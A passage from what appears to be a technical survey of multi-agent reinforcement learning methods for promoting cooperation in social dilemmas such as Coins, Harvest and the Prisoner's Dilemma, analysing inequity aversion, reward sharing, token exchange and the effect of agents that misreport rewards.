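Inequity aversion makes this worse. If both prisoners cooperate, the second is 5 behind and values the outcome at −6 − 5α. If it defects while the first cooperates, it is only 2 behind and values the outcome at −5 − 2α. Defecting therefore gains it 1 + 3α, or 16 if α is 5, compared with 1 without the social term. The gain is the same if the first prisoner defects. The second prisoner can never catch up, but it can narrow the gap by harming its partner, so a term meant to encourage cooperation encourages defection.

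Negative payoffs also cause problems for SVO. When both prisoners cooperate, the first prisoner's payoff is −1 and its partner's is −6, so the ratio is 6 and the angle is 80.5°. The angle would be the same if both payoffs were positive and the partner earned six times as much, but here the partner's sentence is six times as long. If one payoff is positive and the other negative, the angle is negative whichever agent is losing. Demir and colleagues point out that the same angle can therefore describe a selfish agent or a very altruistic one.

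### Normalised traces and local copies

Demir and colleagues change inequity aversion and SVO in three ways. They replace each trace e_i in the comparison with

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

where e_i^min and e_i^max are the lowest and highest values that agent i's trace has reached so far. The normalised trace therefore runs from 0 to 1, and SVO angles stay between 0° and 90°. The agent's own reward remains on its original scale, because the method uses normalised traces only in the social term. (The formula has no value until an agent's trace first changes, since both its numerator and its denominator are then zero.)

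In the prisoners' game, normalisation removes the second prisoner's extra reason to defect. Mutual cooperation now gives that prisoner −6 with no penalty, while defecting against a cooperator gives −5 − β, because it puts the prisoner 1 ahead on the normalised scale. Cooperating is better only if β is above 1, so with the β of 0.05 used earlier, the prisoner would still defect in a single round. Normalised gaps never exceed 1, so the social term needs a large weight to compete with the agent's own reward.

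Demir and colleagues next give each agent its own weight, φ_i, which multiplies α and β in inequity aversion and w in SVO. They compare this to progressive taxation, arguing that agents with greater advantages, or whose actions have larger effects, should have a stronger social term.

The remaining change limits where the readings come from. An agent copies the current normalised trace of every co-player it can see and stores it with the time step. For a co-player it can't see, it copies the most recent estimate, and that estimate's time step, from the records of the agents it can see. Suppose agent B sees agent C at step 40 and records a value of 0.8. If agent A sees B but not C at step 41, A copies the 0.8 and records it as from step 40. If A later sees agent D but still can't see C, and D's record of C is 0.3 from step 55, A replaces its own record with D's more recent one.

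This amounts to keeping the last value read, except that agents can also pass on newer values. As printed, the rule uses only the neighbours' records of an absent co-player, not the agent's own, so an agent that has just lost sight of a co-player could overwrite a recent value with a neighbour's older one.

### Tests in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested the combined method, Fair&Local, with independent Q-learners, each training its own value network on its own experience. They compared Fair&Local agents with selfish learners and with agents using ordinary inequity aversion or SVO. Two agents played Coins and ten played Harvest, with ten training runs for each setting. In this version of Harvest, the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

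In one pair of experiments, low-reward agents got 0.5 for each coin or apple and high-reward agents got 1.5. In Coins, the high-reward agent also lost 3 when the other agent took one of its coins, while the low-reward agent lost only 1.

Selfish learners in Coins took coins of both colours and ended with an average return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but less from the high-reward agent. With Fair&Local inequity aversion, both agents learned faster and came to take only their own coins. Ordinary SVO did little better than selfish learning, but its Fair&Local version was clearly better. SVO also did worse than inequity aversion in the symmetric version of Coins, even with the best settings Demir and colleagues found, so asymmetry alone doesn't explain its poor result here.

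Taking only one's own coins is not the same as maximising the joint return in this game. When the high-reward agent takes one of the low-reward agent's coins, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the joint return rises by 0.5. It rises by the same amount if the low-reward agent takes the coin itself. A high-reward agent trained on the sum of rewards would therefore have no reason to leave those coins to their owner.

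In Harvest, under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind (α = 3). But the formula gives a low-reward agent no incentive to stand still. If it is behind all five high-reward agents, eating an apple earns it 0.5 and also reduces its penalty by (3/9) × 5 × 0.5, or about 0.83. The agents probably failed to learn this because the penalty depended so much on what others ate that they couldn't detect the effect of their own actions.

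Under ordinary SVO, the low-reward agents kept playing but appeared to use the beam against the high-reward agents. Both types hit others about equally often, yet high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Low-reward agents have an incentive to target them, because a removed agent earns nothing for 25 steps and, with the decay settings in these experiments, its trace falls to about 6% of its earlier value, which brings the two types' traces closer together. The evidence for targeting is indirect, because the measures cover how many hits each agent makes and how long each is out, but not who hits whom. High-reward agents might also be hit more often if they spend more time in crowded patches of apples. With Fair&Local SVO, the difference in time out of the game disappeared and the agents harvested more sustainably.

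Two other experiments gave all agents the same rewards but changed what some of their actions did. In Coins, when one agent took a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. In Harvest, half the agents had a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion improved on selfish learning in both games, but in Harvest it widened the gap between the two types of agent. Fair&Local agents learned to cooperate faster in Coins, and the two types of Fair&Local agent behaved more alike in Harvest.

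### Which of the three changes helped?

The main comparisons can't separate the effects of the three changes, because the Fair&Local agents have all three and the ordinary agents have none. Some of the settings partly separate them.

In Coins, each agent's view covers the whole grid, so the agents can always see each other and every reading is current. The local copying rule therefore has no effect, and the improvement must come from normalisation, the weights or both.

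The Harvest experiment with unequal apples gives some evidence for normalisation. Low-reward SVO agents had a φ of 1, so their own social term was no stronger or weaker. If they stopped targeting high-reward agents, the cause must be the normalised traces, the local readings or the high-reward agents' larger weight of 1.5. Normalisation seems the most likely cause because it directly removes the reward gap that gave low-reward agents a reason to fire.

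In the Harvest experiment with wider beams, by contrast, the two types' traces had similar ranges. Normalisation would therefore have treated both types alike, so the different weights better explain why the gap between the types closed.

These weights are probably the weakest part of the method, because the designer has to set them by hand. Demir and colleagues used the following values of φ:

| Type of agent | Coins, inequity aversion | Coins, SVO | Harvest, inequity aversion | Harvest, SVO |
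|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| High-reward | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Standard | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Controls which coins appear | 8 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Wide beam | – | – | 6 | 1.5 |

The weights in Harvest follow the stated principle, since high-reward agents and agents with wider beams have larger ones. The weights in Coins are harder to justify. The low-reward agent does three times as much harm as the high-reward agent when it takes the other's coin, yet its weight is a third as large. The two reasons for a larger weight, being better off and having more effect on others, apply to different agents here. The agent that can control which coins appear also has a smaller weight than its standard partner, although its actions have the larger effect.

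Standard agents have a φ of 13.5 in Coins under inequity aversion, so φ also strengthens the social term overall to make up for the smaller normalised gaps. Some of the improvement may come from this extra tuning. Demir and colleagues also tuned the ordinary methods, but they checked those settings in the symmetric games, whereas they chose φ for each asymmetric game. They suggest that agents could learn the weights during training.

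#### How local is the method?

Demir and colleagues say that local feedback matches the performance of methods with global access. But their global methods also use raw traces and a single weight for everyone. To measure how much performance agents lose by having only local readings, the experiments would need to compare Fair&Local agents with agents that have full access and the same normalised traces and weights. They don't include such agents, so the loss could be zero, or it could be substantial but outweighed by gains from the normalised traces and the change in weights.

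The reported average age of the stored estimates in Harvest fell quickly during training and stayed low, especially with SVO. This is encouraging, but the age depends partly on the agents' own behaviour, since estimates stay fresh only if agents keep meeting. A group that learned to stay in separate patches, which may be a sensible way to harvest, would have older estimates.

The method also needs more access than "local" suggests. Demir and colleagues write that an agent can directly observe how well a visible co-player is doing, but the algorithm copies that co-player's actual trace, calculated from its actual rewards. If rewards were private, an agent would have no first-hand readings to store or pass on unless its co-players chose to report their traces, which they could do falsely. Fair&Local relaxes only the number of co-players an agent must read at once.

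### Is an agent's range a fair unit of comparison?

Normalisation is attractive because it makes the choice of units irrelevant. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by ten would increase both its trace and its range tenfold, so its normalised trace would stay the same. A designer would want this if one manufacturer's robots happen to count rewards in larger numbers than another's.

Normalising rewards is less clearly right when the difference in rewards is real. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to another. The first agent needs three apples for every one the second eats to make their raw rewards equal. If both have had the same chances to eat, equalising their normalised traces gives them about the same number of apples. A designer who wanted the highest total reward would give every apple to the second agent. If the first agent gets less from an apple because it needs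 more food, equal numbers of apples would leave it worse off, and the normalised traces would not show this.

Normalising rewards doesn't always give cooperating players equal payoffs. Demir and colleagues use four asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas from earlier research. After normalisation, mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff in only two of them. In one of the other two, the first player gets 10 for mutual cooperation on a range of 2 to 13, and the second gets 13 on a range of 2 to 15. Their normalised payoffs are about 0.73 and 0.85, so if the first player were inequity-averse, it would still be penalised for being behind a partner that cooperated fully.

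Sequential games add a further difficulty, because the argument for normalisation refers to the lowest and highest rewards an agent could get, while the formula uses the lowest and highest trace it has had so far. The two agree reasonably well in the experiments with unequal rewards, because both types of agent had similar opportunities and Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled early in training. They can differ greatly if agents take different roles. Suppose one agent in Cleanup has eaten an apple at every step and reached a trace of 10, while another has spent its time cleaning and never had a trace above 1. When the cleaner next eats an apple, its normalised trace is 1, the same as the eater's at its peak. Inequity aversion would then treat them as equals, although the cleaner may never have had the chance to earn more.

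A single extreme event can also distort the range. In the version of Harvest with fines, an agent that loses 50 once may have a range from −50 to 10. When its trace returns to 0, its normalised trace is 50/60, or about 0.83. A co-player that has never been fined and has a range from 0 to 10 has a normalised trace of 0 when its trace is 0. The fined agent would appear to be doing much better, even though neither has eaten anything recently. In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, the beam takes no reward from its target, so their Harvest results don't test this case.

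## Can agents tell each other their rewards?

An agent with a private reward can still send messages about it. The most informative option is to send the reward itself at every step. The agent can also share less, such as its rewards at only some steps, the parameters of its critic, or a token that shows only whether its situation has improved. Sharing less keeps more of the agent's information private, but recipients learn less about how it is doing.

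### Sharing every reward

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, describe a method called FCGrad. Each agent trains its own networks on its own observations, but the agents share their rewards with each other. Each agent has two critics. One predicts the agent's own return, and the other predicts the collective return, defined as the average of all agents' returns. The agent uses each critic to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change its policy's parameters to raise the return that critic predicts fastest.

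If the two gradients, g_ind and g_col, don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted average of them. They conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that following one would lower the other return. The agent then follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other. If its own return is lower, it uses

g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / |g_col|²) × g_col

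Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g_ind = (3, −1) and g_col = (0, 2). Their inner product is −2, so the gradients conflict. If the agent's own return is lower, the formula gives (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The agent changes only the first parameter, which raises its own return without affecting the collective return. If the collective return is lower, the agent adjusts g_col in the same way and gets (0.6, 1.8), which raises the collective return without affecting its own.

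Kim and Sycara prove that an agent's update lowers neither its own return nor the average return if both are smooth functions of the parameters and the steps are small enough. They also prove that the gap between an agent's return and the average shrinks to zero, provided that the step sizes meet certain conditions and that conflicts keep recurring while a gap remains. If the gap closes for every agent, all the returns are equal. However, the first guarantee doesn't cover the other agents' individual returns, which can fall even as the average rises, so extending it to a whole group that learns at once seems to need a further argument. In versions of Coins, Cleanup and Harvest that favour some agents over others, they report higher collective returns than earlier methods, without a loss of fairness.

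Without the shared rewards, the collective critic would have no training target. The group's average reward would be enough to train it, but in a group of two, each agent could work out the other's reward from the average and its own.

### Sharing some rewards

Agents using DRIVE, a method from Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, send their rewards only after steps that went at least as well as expected. After each step, an agent calculates

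r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where V is its critic's prediction. If the result isn't negative, the agent sends its reward to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current training epoch and sends back the difference. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

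Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and suppose agent 1 keeps defecting while agent 2 keeps cooperating.

1. Agent 1 gets 4 and sends this number. Agent 2 gets 0 and sends nothing, because Altmann and colleagues assume that an exploited agent does worse than it expected.
2. Agent 2's average reward is 0, so it sends back 0 − 4 = −4.
3. Agent 1 learns from 4 − 4 = 0, and agent 2 learns from 0 + 4 = 4.

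The exchange has swapped the two agents' payoffs. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (3 instead of 0) and against a defector (4 instead of 1). Altmann and colleagues prove that the swap makes cooperating the better choice in every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

The full swap happens only if agent 2's average reward is 0. If both agents had cooperated until then, agent 2's average would be close to 3 and its response close to −1. Agent 1 would then learn from a reward of about 3, the same as if it had cooperated. A first defection therefore gains nothing, and only repeated defection is punished. Altmann and colleagues used the average reward rather than the latest one so that a single unlucky step would not trigger large penalties.

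DRIVE provides little privacy. Agents send their actual rewards, and a sender can find a neighbour's average by adding its own reward to the difference it gets back. In the example, agent 1 learns from a total of 4 + (0 − 4) = 0, which is agent 2's average because agent 1's own reward cancels out.

### Averaging critics

In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), each agent observes the full state and everyone's actions but only its own reward. The agents' shared objective is to maximise the network's average return. They send their neighbours the parameters of their critics instead of their rewards. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the version in which the critic estimates the value of joint actions.

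1. It updates μ_i, a running average of its own reward.
2. It calculates its critic's error, r_i − μ_i + Q_i(next state, next actions) − Q_i(state, actions), where Q_i is the critic's estimate.
3. It adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce this error.
4. It updates its policy, using its critic to judge its latest action.
5. It replaces its critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

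A simplified example shows why the last step works. Two agents must choose between plan A, which gives them rewards of 6 and 2, and plan B, which gives them 3 and 7. Both critics start with an estimate of q for plan A, and each agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards its own reward. The estimates become q + 0.1(6 − q) and q + 0.1(2 − q). Their average is q + 0.1(4 − q), which is what a single critic would have learned from the average reward of 4. After many repetitions, both agents value plan A at 4 and plan B at 5. Agent 1 then prefers plan B, although its own reward would be higher under plan A.

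Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge if the critics are linear, meaning that each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. Averaging the weights of linear critics also averages their estimates, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and agents that choose their actions independently once they have seen the state. Under any policy, it must be possible to reach every state from every other, and the states must not follow a fixed cycle. Agents must also update their policies much more slowly than their critics. The network's links may change over time, but information must still reach every agent, since two groups that never communicated would each learn only their own average. The algorithms may not find the best joint policy, because gradient methods can settle on a policy that small changes can't improve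 but larger ones could.

The assumption that every agent sees the full state and all actions rules out games like Cleanup, where agents see only part of the map. Sharing parameters also doesn't always keep rewards private. If agent 2 knows that both critics valued plan A at 4 and then receives a value of 4.2 from agent 1, it can infer that agent 1's reward was 6. This is harder in a large network, where the recipient doesn't know which other values the sender has averaged.

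### Sending tokens

An agent reveals least if it only signals whether its situation has improved. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Phan, Sommer and colleagues extend MATE, a method they first presented in 2022. An agent judges each step by the same formula as in DRIVE. If the result isn't negative, the agent sends its neighbours a token of fixed value. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and applies the formula again. If its situation hasn't become worse, it accepts and sends back a token of the same value. Otherwise it refuses and sends back a negative token.

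An agent learns from its own reward, plus one token if any neighbour sent it a request, plus the lowest response to its own request. A single refusal therefore determines the last term even if all the other neighbours accept.

Suppose two agents play Coins with tokens worth 1 and judge each step by its reward alone, without the critics' predictions. If agent 1 takes agent 2's coin, it gets 1 and sends a token. Agent 2 has lost 2, and the token brings it only to −1, so it refuses. Agent 1 then learns from a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. If neither agent takes a coin, both get 0, so each sends a token and accepts the other's.

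| Agent 1's action | Its reward in the game | Reward it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Takes agent 2's coin | 1 | 0 |
| Takes nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Takes its own coin | 1 | 3 |

Taking the other agent's coin is now worse than taking nothing, though it used to be better. In the experiments, MATE agents had the highest collective return in both two-player and four-player Coins. They also did as well as LOLA and LIO agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that judged each step by comparing its reward with their past average, rather than using a critic's prediction, ended up defecting in that game. The method therefore depends on each agent judging its own situation well.

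#### The size of the token

With tokens of 0.25 in the example above, agent 1 would take the other's coin, because that would be worth 0.75 and taking nothing would be worth 0.5. A token of 2 would fully offset agent 2's loss, so agent 2 would accept. In four-player Coins, Phan and colleagues found that agents defected more often with small tokens, and that with large tokens one agent often "bribed" the others to leave the coins to it. In Harvest, when tokens were large, agents could earn more reward by exchanging them for doing nothing than by picking apples.

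The right token size depends on the scale of the rewards. According to Altmann and colleagues, a token in the Prisoner's Dilemma must be worth at least the loss from being exploited, and at least a third of the gain from exploiting a cooperator. With the payoffs used here, the minimum is 1. If all payoffs were ten times larger, it would be 10.

Altmann and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards during training. In one test, the rewards gradually rose to about five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. When the rewards changed, MATE agents kept cooperating only in Harvest, and only when the rewards rose gradually. In some of the other tests, they did worse than selfish learners. DRIVE agents were barely affected, except for brief dips in a test where the rewards repeatedly approached zero. When the rewards didn't change, neither method was clearly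 better.

DRIVE adapts to these changes because its messages contain actual rewards. However, these changes scaled every agent's rewards by the same factor at the same time, and DRIVE has trouble when only one agent's rewards change. Suppose agent 1's rewards are in units that make them ten times larger, and both agents send requests. If both cooperate, agent 1 gets 30 and its partner gets 3, so agent 1 learns from 30 − 27 − 27 = −24. If both defect, it learns from −8. Agent 1 therefore learns from a higher reward under mutual defection, only because of its units.

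*MEDIATE* (2024) and *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, by Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, also try to replace the fixed token with one that adapts. Phan and colleagues suggest that agents could agree on a token's value by exchanging their average rewards, but this would reveal some of what the tokens were meant to hide.

### Paying others a share

Agents can also depend on one another's rewards without sending messages. In Guo and colleagues' reward exchange, for example, each agent keeps only a share s of its reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats this exchange as a contract that agents make in advance. Each agent benefits when its co-players do well because it receives part of their rewards, so it doesn't need to read those rewards.

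The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating is better whenever the partner's payoff has a weight above 0.25, so the self-interest level is 0.75. Willis and colleagues also discuss a game in which each of n players can put a dollar into a fund, which multiplies the money by k and divides it equally. After the exchange, a player who keeps a share s of their own reward loses s dollars by contributing and gains k/n, so players contribute if s is below k/n. With five players and a multiplier of 2, that threshold is 0.4. The self-interest level can't be lower than 1/n in any social dilemma, because at that share every agent receives the group's average reward, and cooperating always raises the average.

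In Harvest and Cleanup, researchers have to estimate the level by training agents. Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time until there were seven. They then lowered s in stages as training continued. The test is demanding because agents must abandon their selfish habits to pass it. The table gives the average collective return over five training runs for values of s near the threshold.

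| Share kept | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimate is the largest share whose return isn't statistically worse than the best return. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup, so agents had to give away around 70% or more of their rewards, about 12% to each co-player. The Cleanup result depends on the statistical threshold. Willis and colleagues counted a difference as real if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value at a share of 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would be the same as in Harvest.

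In a third game, with several kinds of mushroom, exchanging rewards didn't help. The group did best when one agent defected, so the game wasn't a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition. One kind of mushroom rewards everyone when an agent eats it. Eating it also makes more of that kind grow, so even a selfish agent eventually benefits.

Paying another agent a share of one's reward and reporting that reward amount to the same calculation in a simulator, but outside one, agents need something they can hand over. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, which would give each nation less reason to overfish. A nation that received these payments could benefit from healthier fish stocks without seeing the others' accounts, but it would have to trust them not to hide part of their profits.

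### False reports

Suppose the agents in the two-plan example report their rewards and choose the plan with the higher reported total, but Agent 1 triples every reward it reports.

| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Plan B | 3 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

Plan A now has the higher reported total, 20 to 16. Agent 1 earns 6 instead of 3, agent 2 earns 2 instead of 7, and the true total falls from 10 to 8. Agent 1 could have gotten plan A chosen by multiplying its reports by anything above 5/3. If agent 2 also triples its reports, plan B wins again, 30 to 24, so each agent has a reason to exaggerate more than the other.

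Rescaling each agent's reports to run from 0 to 1 would cancel the tripling, but it would leave the plans tied at 1 each. The reports would no longer show that agent 2 gains more from plan B than agent 1 loses. Economists have designed payment rules under which an agent does best by reporting honestly, but these rules require a currency that agents can pay in.

The most useful lie depends on the method. Adding a constant to every report doesn't affect the choice between the plans. But in FCGrad, an agent that subtracts a constant from every reward it reports makes the collective return look lower without changing that return's gradient. Its co-players are then more likely to conclude that they are better off than average, and so to put the collective return before their own when the two conflict. Under reward exchange, an agent gains by hiding some of its reward, because it then gives less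 away.

#### One dishonest agent in a network

Averaging critics doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. If agent 1 trains its critic on tripled rewards, the averages become 10 for plan A and 8 for plan B. It can get its way even without exaggerating. Suppose it ignores agent 2's messages and keeps sending its true values, 6 for plan A and 3 for plan B. Agent 2 continues to move a tenth of the way towards its own reward and then average the result with what it receives. Its values settle at

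(0.1 × 2 + 6) / 1.1 ≈ 5.6 for plan A

(0.1 × 7 + 3) / 1.1 ≈ 3.4 for plan B

It now prefers plan A, which gives it a reward of 2 instead of 7. With smaller learning steps, its values come even closer to agent 1's, and proofs of convergence usually require the steps to shrink towards zero. In a larger connected network, one agent that always ignores the others' values could eventually bring all their values to its own.

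*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies attacks on networks of this type. Zhang and colleagues list robustness to malicious attacks among the advantages of having no central controller. A network without a controller is robust to attacks that would disable one, but the calculation above shows that it isn't robust to a dishonest member.

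A common defence in networks that average numbers is to discard the highest and lowest values received. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) addresses how to make consensus learning resilient. Discarding extremes can distort the average even when everyone is honest. If four agents value a plan at 3 and a fifth truly values it at 20, the average is 6.4, but discarding the highest and lowest values reduces it to 3, so the agent with the most at stake has no influence.

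#### Agents that break the token protocol

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that didn't follow the protocol. In some runs it took no part in the exchange, in others it sent no requests, and in others it ignored the responses to its own requests. In Coins with four players, all three reduced cooperation, and taking no part reduced it most, but the group still did better than selfish learners. In Harvest with twelve players, where agents communicate only with those they can see, one such agent made no noticeable difference.

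They also made messages fail at random. A request has to be both sent and received, and so does the response. If each of these four steps fails 40% of the time, about 36% of requests arrive and 13% of exchanges are completed. Cooperation in Harvest barely fell at a 40% failure rate but dropped sharply at 80%. In Coins it began to fall at 10%, but even at 80% it stayed above the level of selfish learners.

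None of these tests included an agent that sent false tokens. Such an agent could refuse every request, but turning an acceptance into a refusal lowers the reward a co-player learns from by two tokens at most. DRIVE has no such limit. Suppose a cooperator earns 3 and four honest neighbours respond with 0. If a fifth falsely responds with −10, the cooperator learns from −7. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false responses could undermine cooperation, but they suggest that the method still works as long as most responses are truthful. This seems doubtful, because an agent uses only the lowest response it receives.

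DRIVE also relies on defectors to report their own rewards. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't send its reward, it keeps its 4 and its partner keeps 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding the reward brings no stable advantage because the agent also loses the benefits of the exchange. But in the two-player game, the defector's 4 is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

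A selfish designer can do even better with an agent that reports honestly but ignores the penalties. A partner that follows the protocol trains on a reward of 4 when it cooperates with this defector and 1 when it defects, so it learns to keep cooperating, although it actually earns 0 in every round. Neither DRIVE nor MATE can force an agent to subtract a penalty from its own reward, because the penalty is only a number in that agent's training program.

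### When honest reporting is a fair assumption

Honest reporting is a reasonable assumption if one operator runs all the agents, as with a fleet of warehouse robots. The operator writes the software that calculates and sends the rewards. It wants a high total for the fleet, so it gains nothing from making one robot exaggerate. This fits Zhang and colleagues' setting, where all agents have the same goal. Agents with different owners may also be able to rely on reports that outsiders can check, such as the number of parcels each has delivered. The assumption is much weaker for cars from competing manufacturers, because each company could benefit if other cars gave way to its own.

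Even a single operator has to deal with errors. If a faulty sensor tripled one robot's readings, the fleet would choose plan A just as if the robot had lied.

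## Can an agent judge others' outcomes from its own experience?

An agent that can't read or trust reports of its co-players' rewards can still estimate them by watching what happens to its co-players and working out what the same events would be worth to itself. In Cleanup, an agent knows from its own experience that eating an apple earns a reward of 1, so it can credit a co-player with 1 when it sees that co-player eat one. The co-player can't lie about its reward because the estimate doesn't use any message from it. The estimate is correct only if the agent sees the relevant event and the co-player values that event in the same way.

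### Changing places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, applied this idea to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action. Their agent, Empathic DQN, has two such networks. The first learns how valuable actions are to the agent itself. The second chooses the actions, and its training target is

β × (r + γ × highest value in the next state) + (1 − β) × γ × (highest value in the next state with the two agents' positions swapped)

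The first network supplies both values, so the agent judges the other's position by its own standards. β sets how selfish the agent is. When β is 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is 0, it considers only the other agent.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps working. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, and the cat leaves the room if it is harmed. The cat is the only danger, so a selfish robot benefits from getting rid of it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps.

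In the other test, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1 to whoever collects it, and each further battery is worth 0.1 less. A robot with four batteries gains 0.6 from a fifth, while a human with none would gain 1. Later effects aside, a robot that weighs both gains equally should leave the battery whenever the human has more than a 60% chance of getting it. Robots with β = 0.5 divided the batteries most equally, and robots with β = 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human.

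The program, not the agent, worked out what the robot would see from the cat's position, even when the cat was outside the robot's view. Bussmann and colleagues call this requirement onerous and suggest that agents could eventually learn to swap perspectives themselves.

### Scoring other cars by what they do

Researchers on self-driving cars have used a simpler substitute, in which the designer chooses which visible quantities show that another driver is doing well. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) weights a car's own driving score by the cosine of an SVO angle and other vehicles' scores by the sine, much as Madhushani and colleagues did with rewards. A human-driven car's score is, for example, its speed divided by a power of its distance from the self-driving car, so nearby cars count more. The cars also share a reward when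 a vehicle merges successfully. In simulated traffic, the altruistic cars enabled more successful merges than selfish ones.

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) used a similar mixture for a single car joining a motorway. The score for the surrounding cars depends on the gaps between vehicles and falls if the merging car is slower than the car behind it. Merging at 20 metres per second in front of a car travelling at 26 therefore lowers this score by 6 times a weight that the designer sets.

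These scores don't require access to another driver's reward, but they don't come from the agent's own experience either. A driver who slows down to look for an exit would get a low speed score despite doing what they want.

### Learning a model of one's own reward

In their October 2026 preprint, Mohamed and colleagues let each agent learn what events are worth. During training, the agent receives every co-player's transitions (what the co-player observed, what it did and what it observed next), but the only rewards it receives are its own. The agents exchange no messages and share no networks.

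1. The agent trains a reward model on its own transitions, so that the model predicts the reward from the observation, the action and the next observation.
2. It applies the same model to each co-player's transitions. If a co-player eats an apple, the model predicts roughly what the agent would have earned by eating it.
3. It adds up the predictions for each co-player in a reward trace, as inequity-averse agents do with real rewards.
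4. It uses these estimated traces in a social term.

The model can evaluate transitions from anywhere on the map because each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to. An agent that only cleans stops seeing examples of apple rewards, and its model can forget them, so each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded transitions and continues to train the model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

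Mohamed and colleagues tried three social terms: benevolence, social value orientation (SVO) and inequity aversion. A benevolent agent adds its co-players' average trace, multiplied by a weight, to its objective. An SVO agent uses a weighted mixture of its own trace and that average.

#### In the reward or in the policy update

The first way to use the estimates, Self-Referenced Reward (SRR), adds the social term to the agent's reward. The policy and the critic learn from the sum, so a bad estimate affects both.

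The second, Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA), leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action. Besides scoring its own steps in the usual way, an SRA agent applies its critic to each co-player's observations and calculates

estimated reward + γV(co-player's next observation) − V(co-player's observation)

This score measures how much better the co-player's step went than the agent's own critic would have predicted in that position. The algorithm combines these scores over the following steps and puts them on a common scale. A benevolent agent then weights its action by its own score plus a multiple of its co-players' average score.

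Suppose an agent cleans the river, and its own score is −0.5 because it could have been eating. Its co-players' average score is 0.8. If the agent adds twice that average to its own score, the total is −0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1, so it becomes more likely to clean in that situation, whereas a selfish learner would become less likely to.

SRA is better suited to benevolence than to inequity aversion. In SRR, being ahead lowers the agent's reward, so the agent can learn to avoid it. SRA has no such penalty in its return. Being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to its co-players' scores.

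#### The look-ahead

A trace records what a co-player has already earned, so a cleaner looks poor even if apples are about to grow for it. Some SRR agents therefore compare

trace + ((1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)) × γ × V(co-player's next observation)

where V is the agent's own critic. The fraction puts the critic's prediction on the same scale as the trace. With γ at 0.99 and γλ at 0.9, a position from which an agent would eat an apple at every later step has a value of 100 and adds 9.9. A cleaner with a trace of 0 and good prospects can therefore count as nearly level with an agent that has been eating all along and has a trace of 10.

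### Results in three games

All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Mohamed and colleagues compared their agents with selfish learners and with agents that used the same social terms but read their co-players' true rewards. They chose each method's settings using three training runs, then retrained it from scratch with eight random seeds not used for tuning. In the main experiments, agents saw the whole map.

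#### Escape Room

In groups of five, where the best total is 17, selfish learners earned about 0. Benevolent agents with true rewards reached 17, as did inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead. Benevolent SRA agents averaged 15.75.

Benevolent SRR agents without the look-ahead earned no reward. An agent that has never gone through an open door has never received the reward for it, so its model can't identify that reward when another agent gets it. At this stage the critic already assigns different values to different positions, which is enough for the look-ahead to start cooperation.

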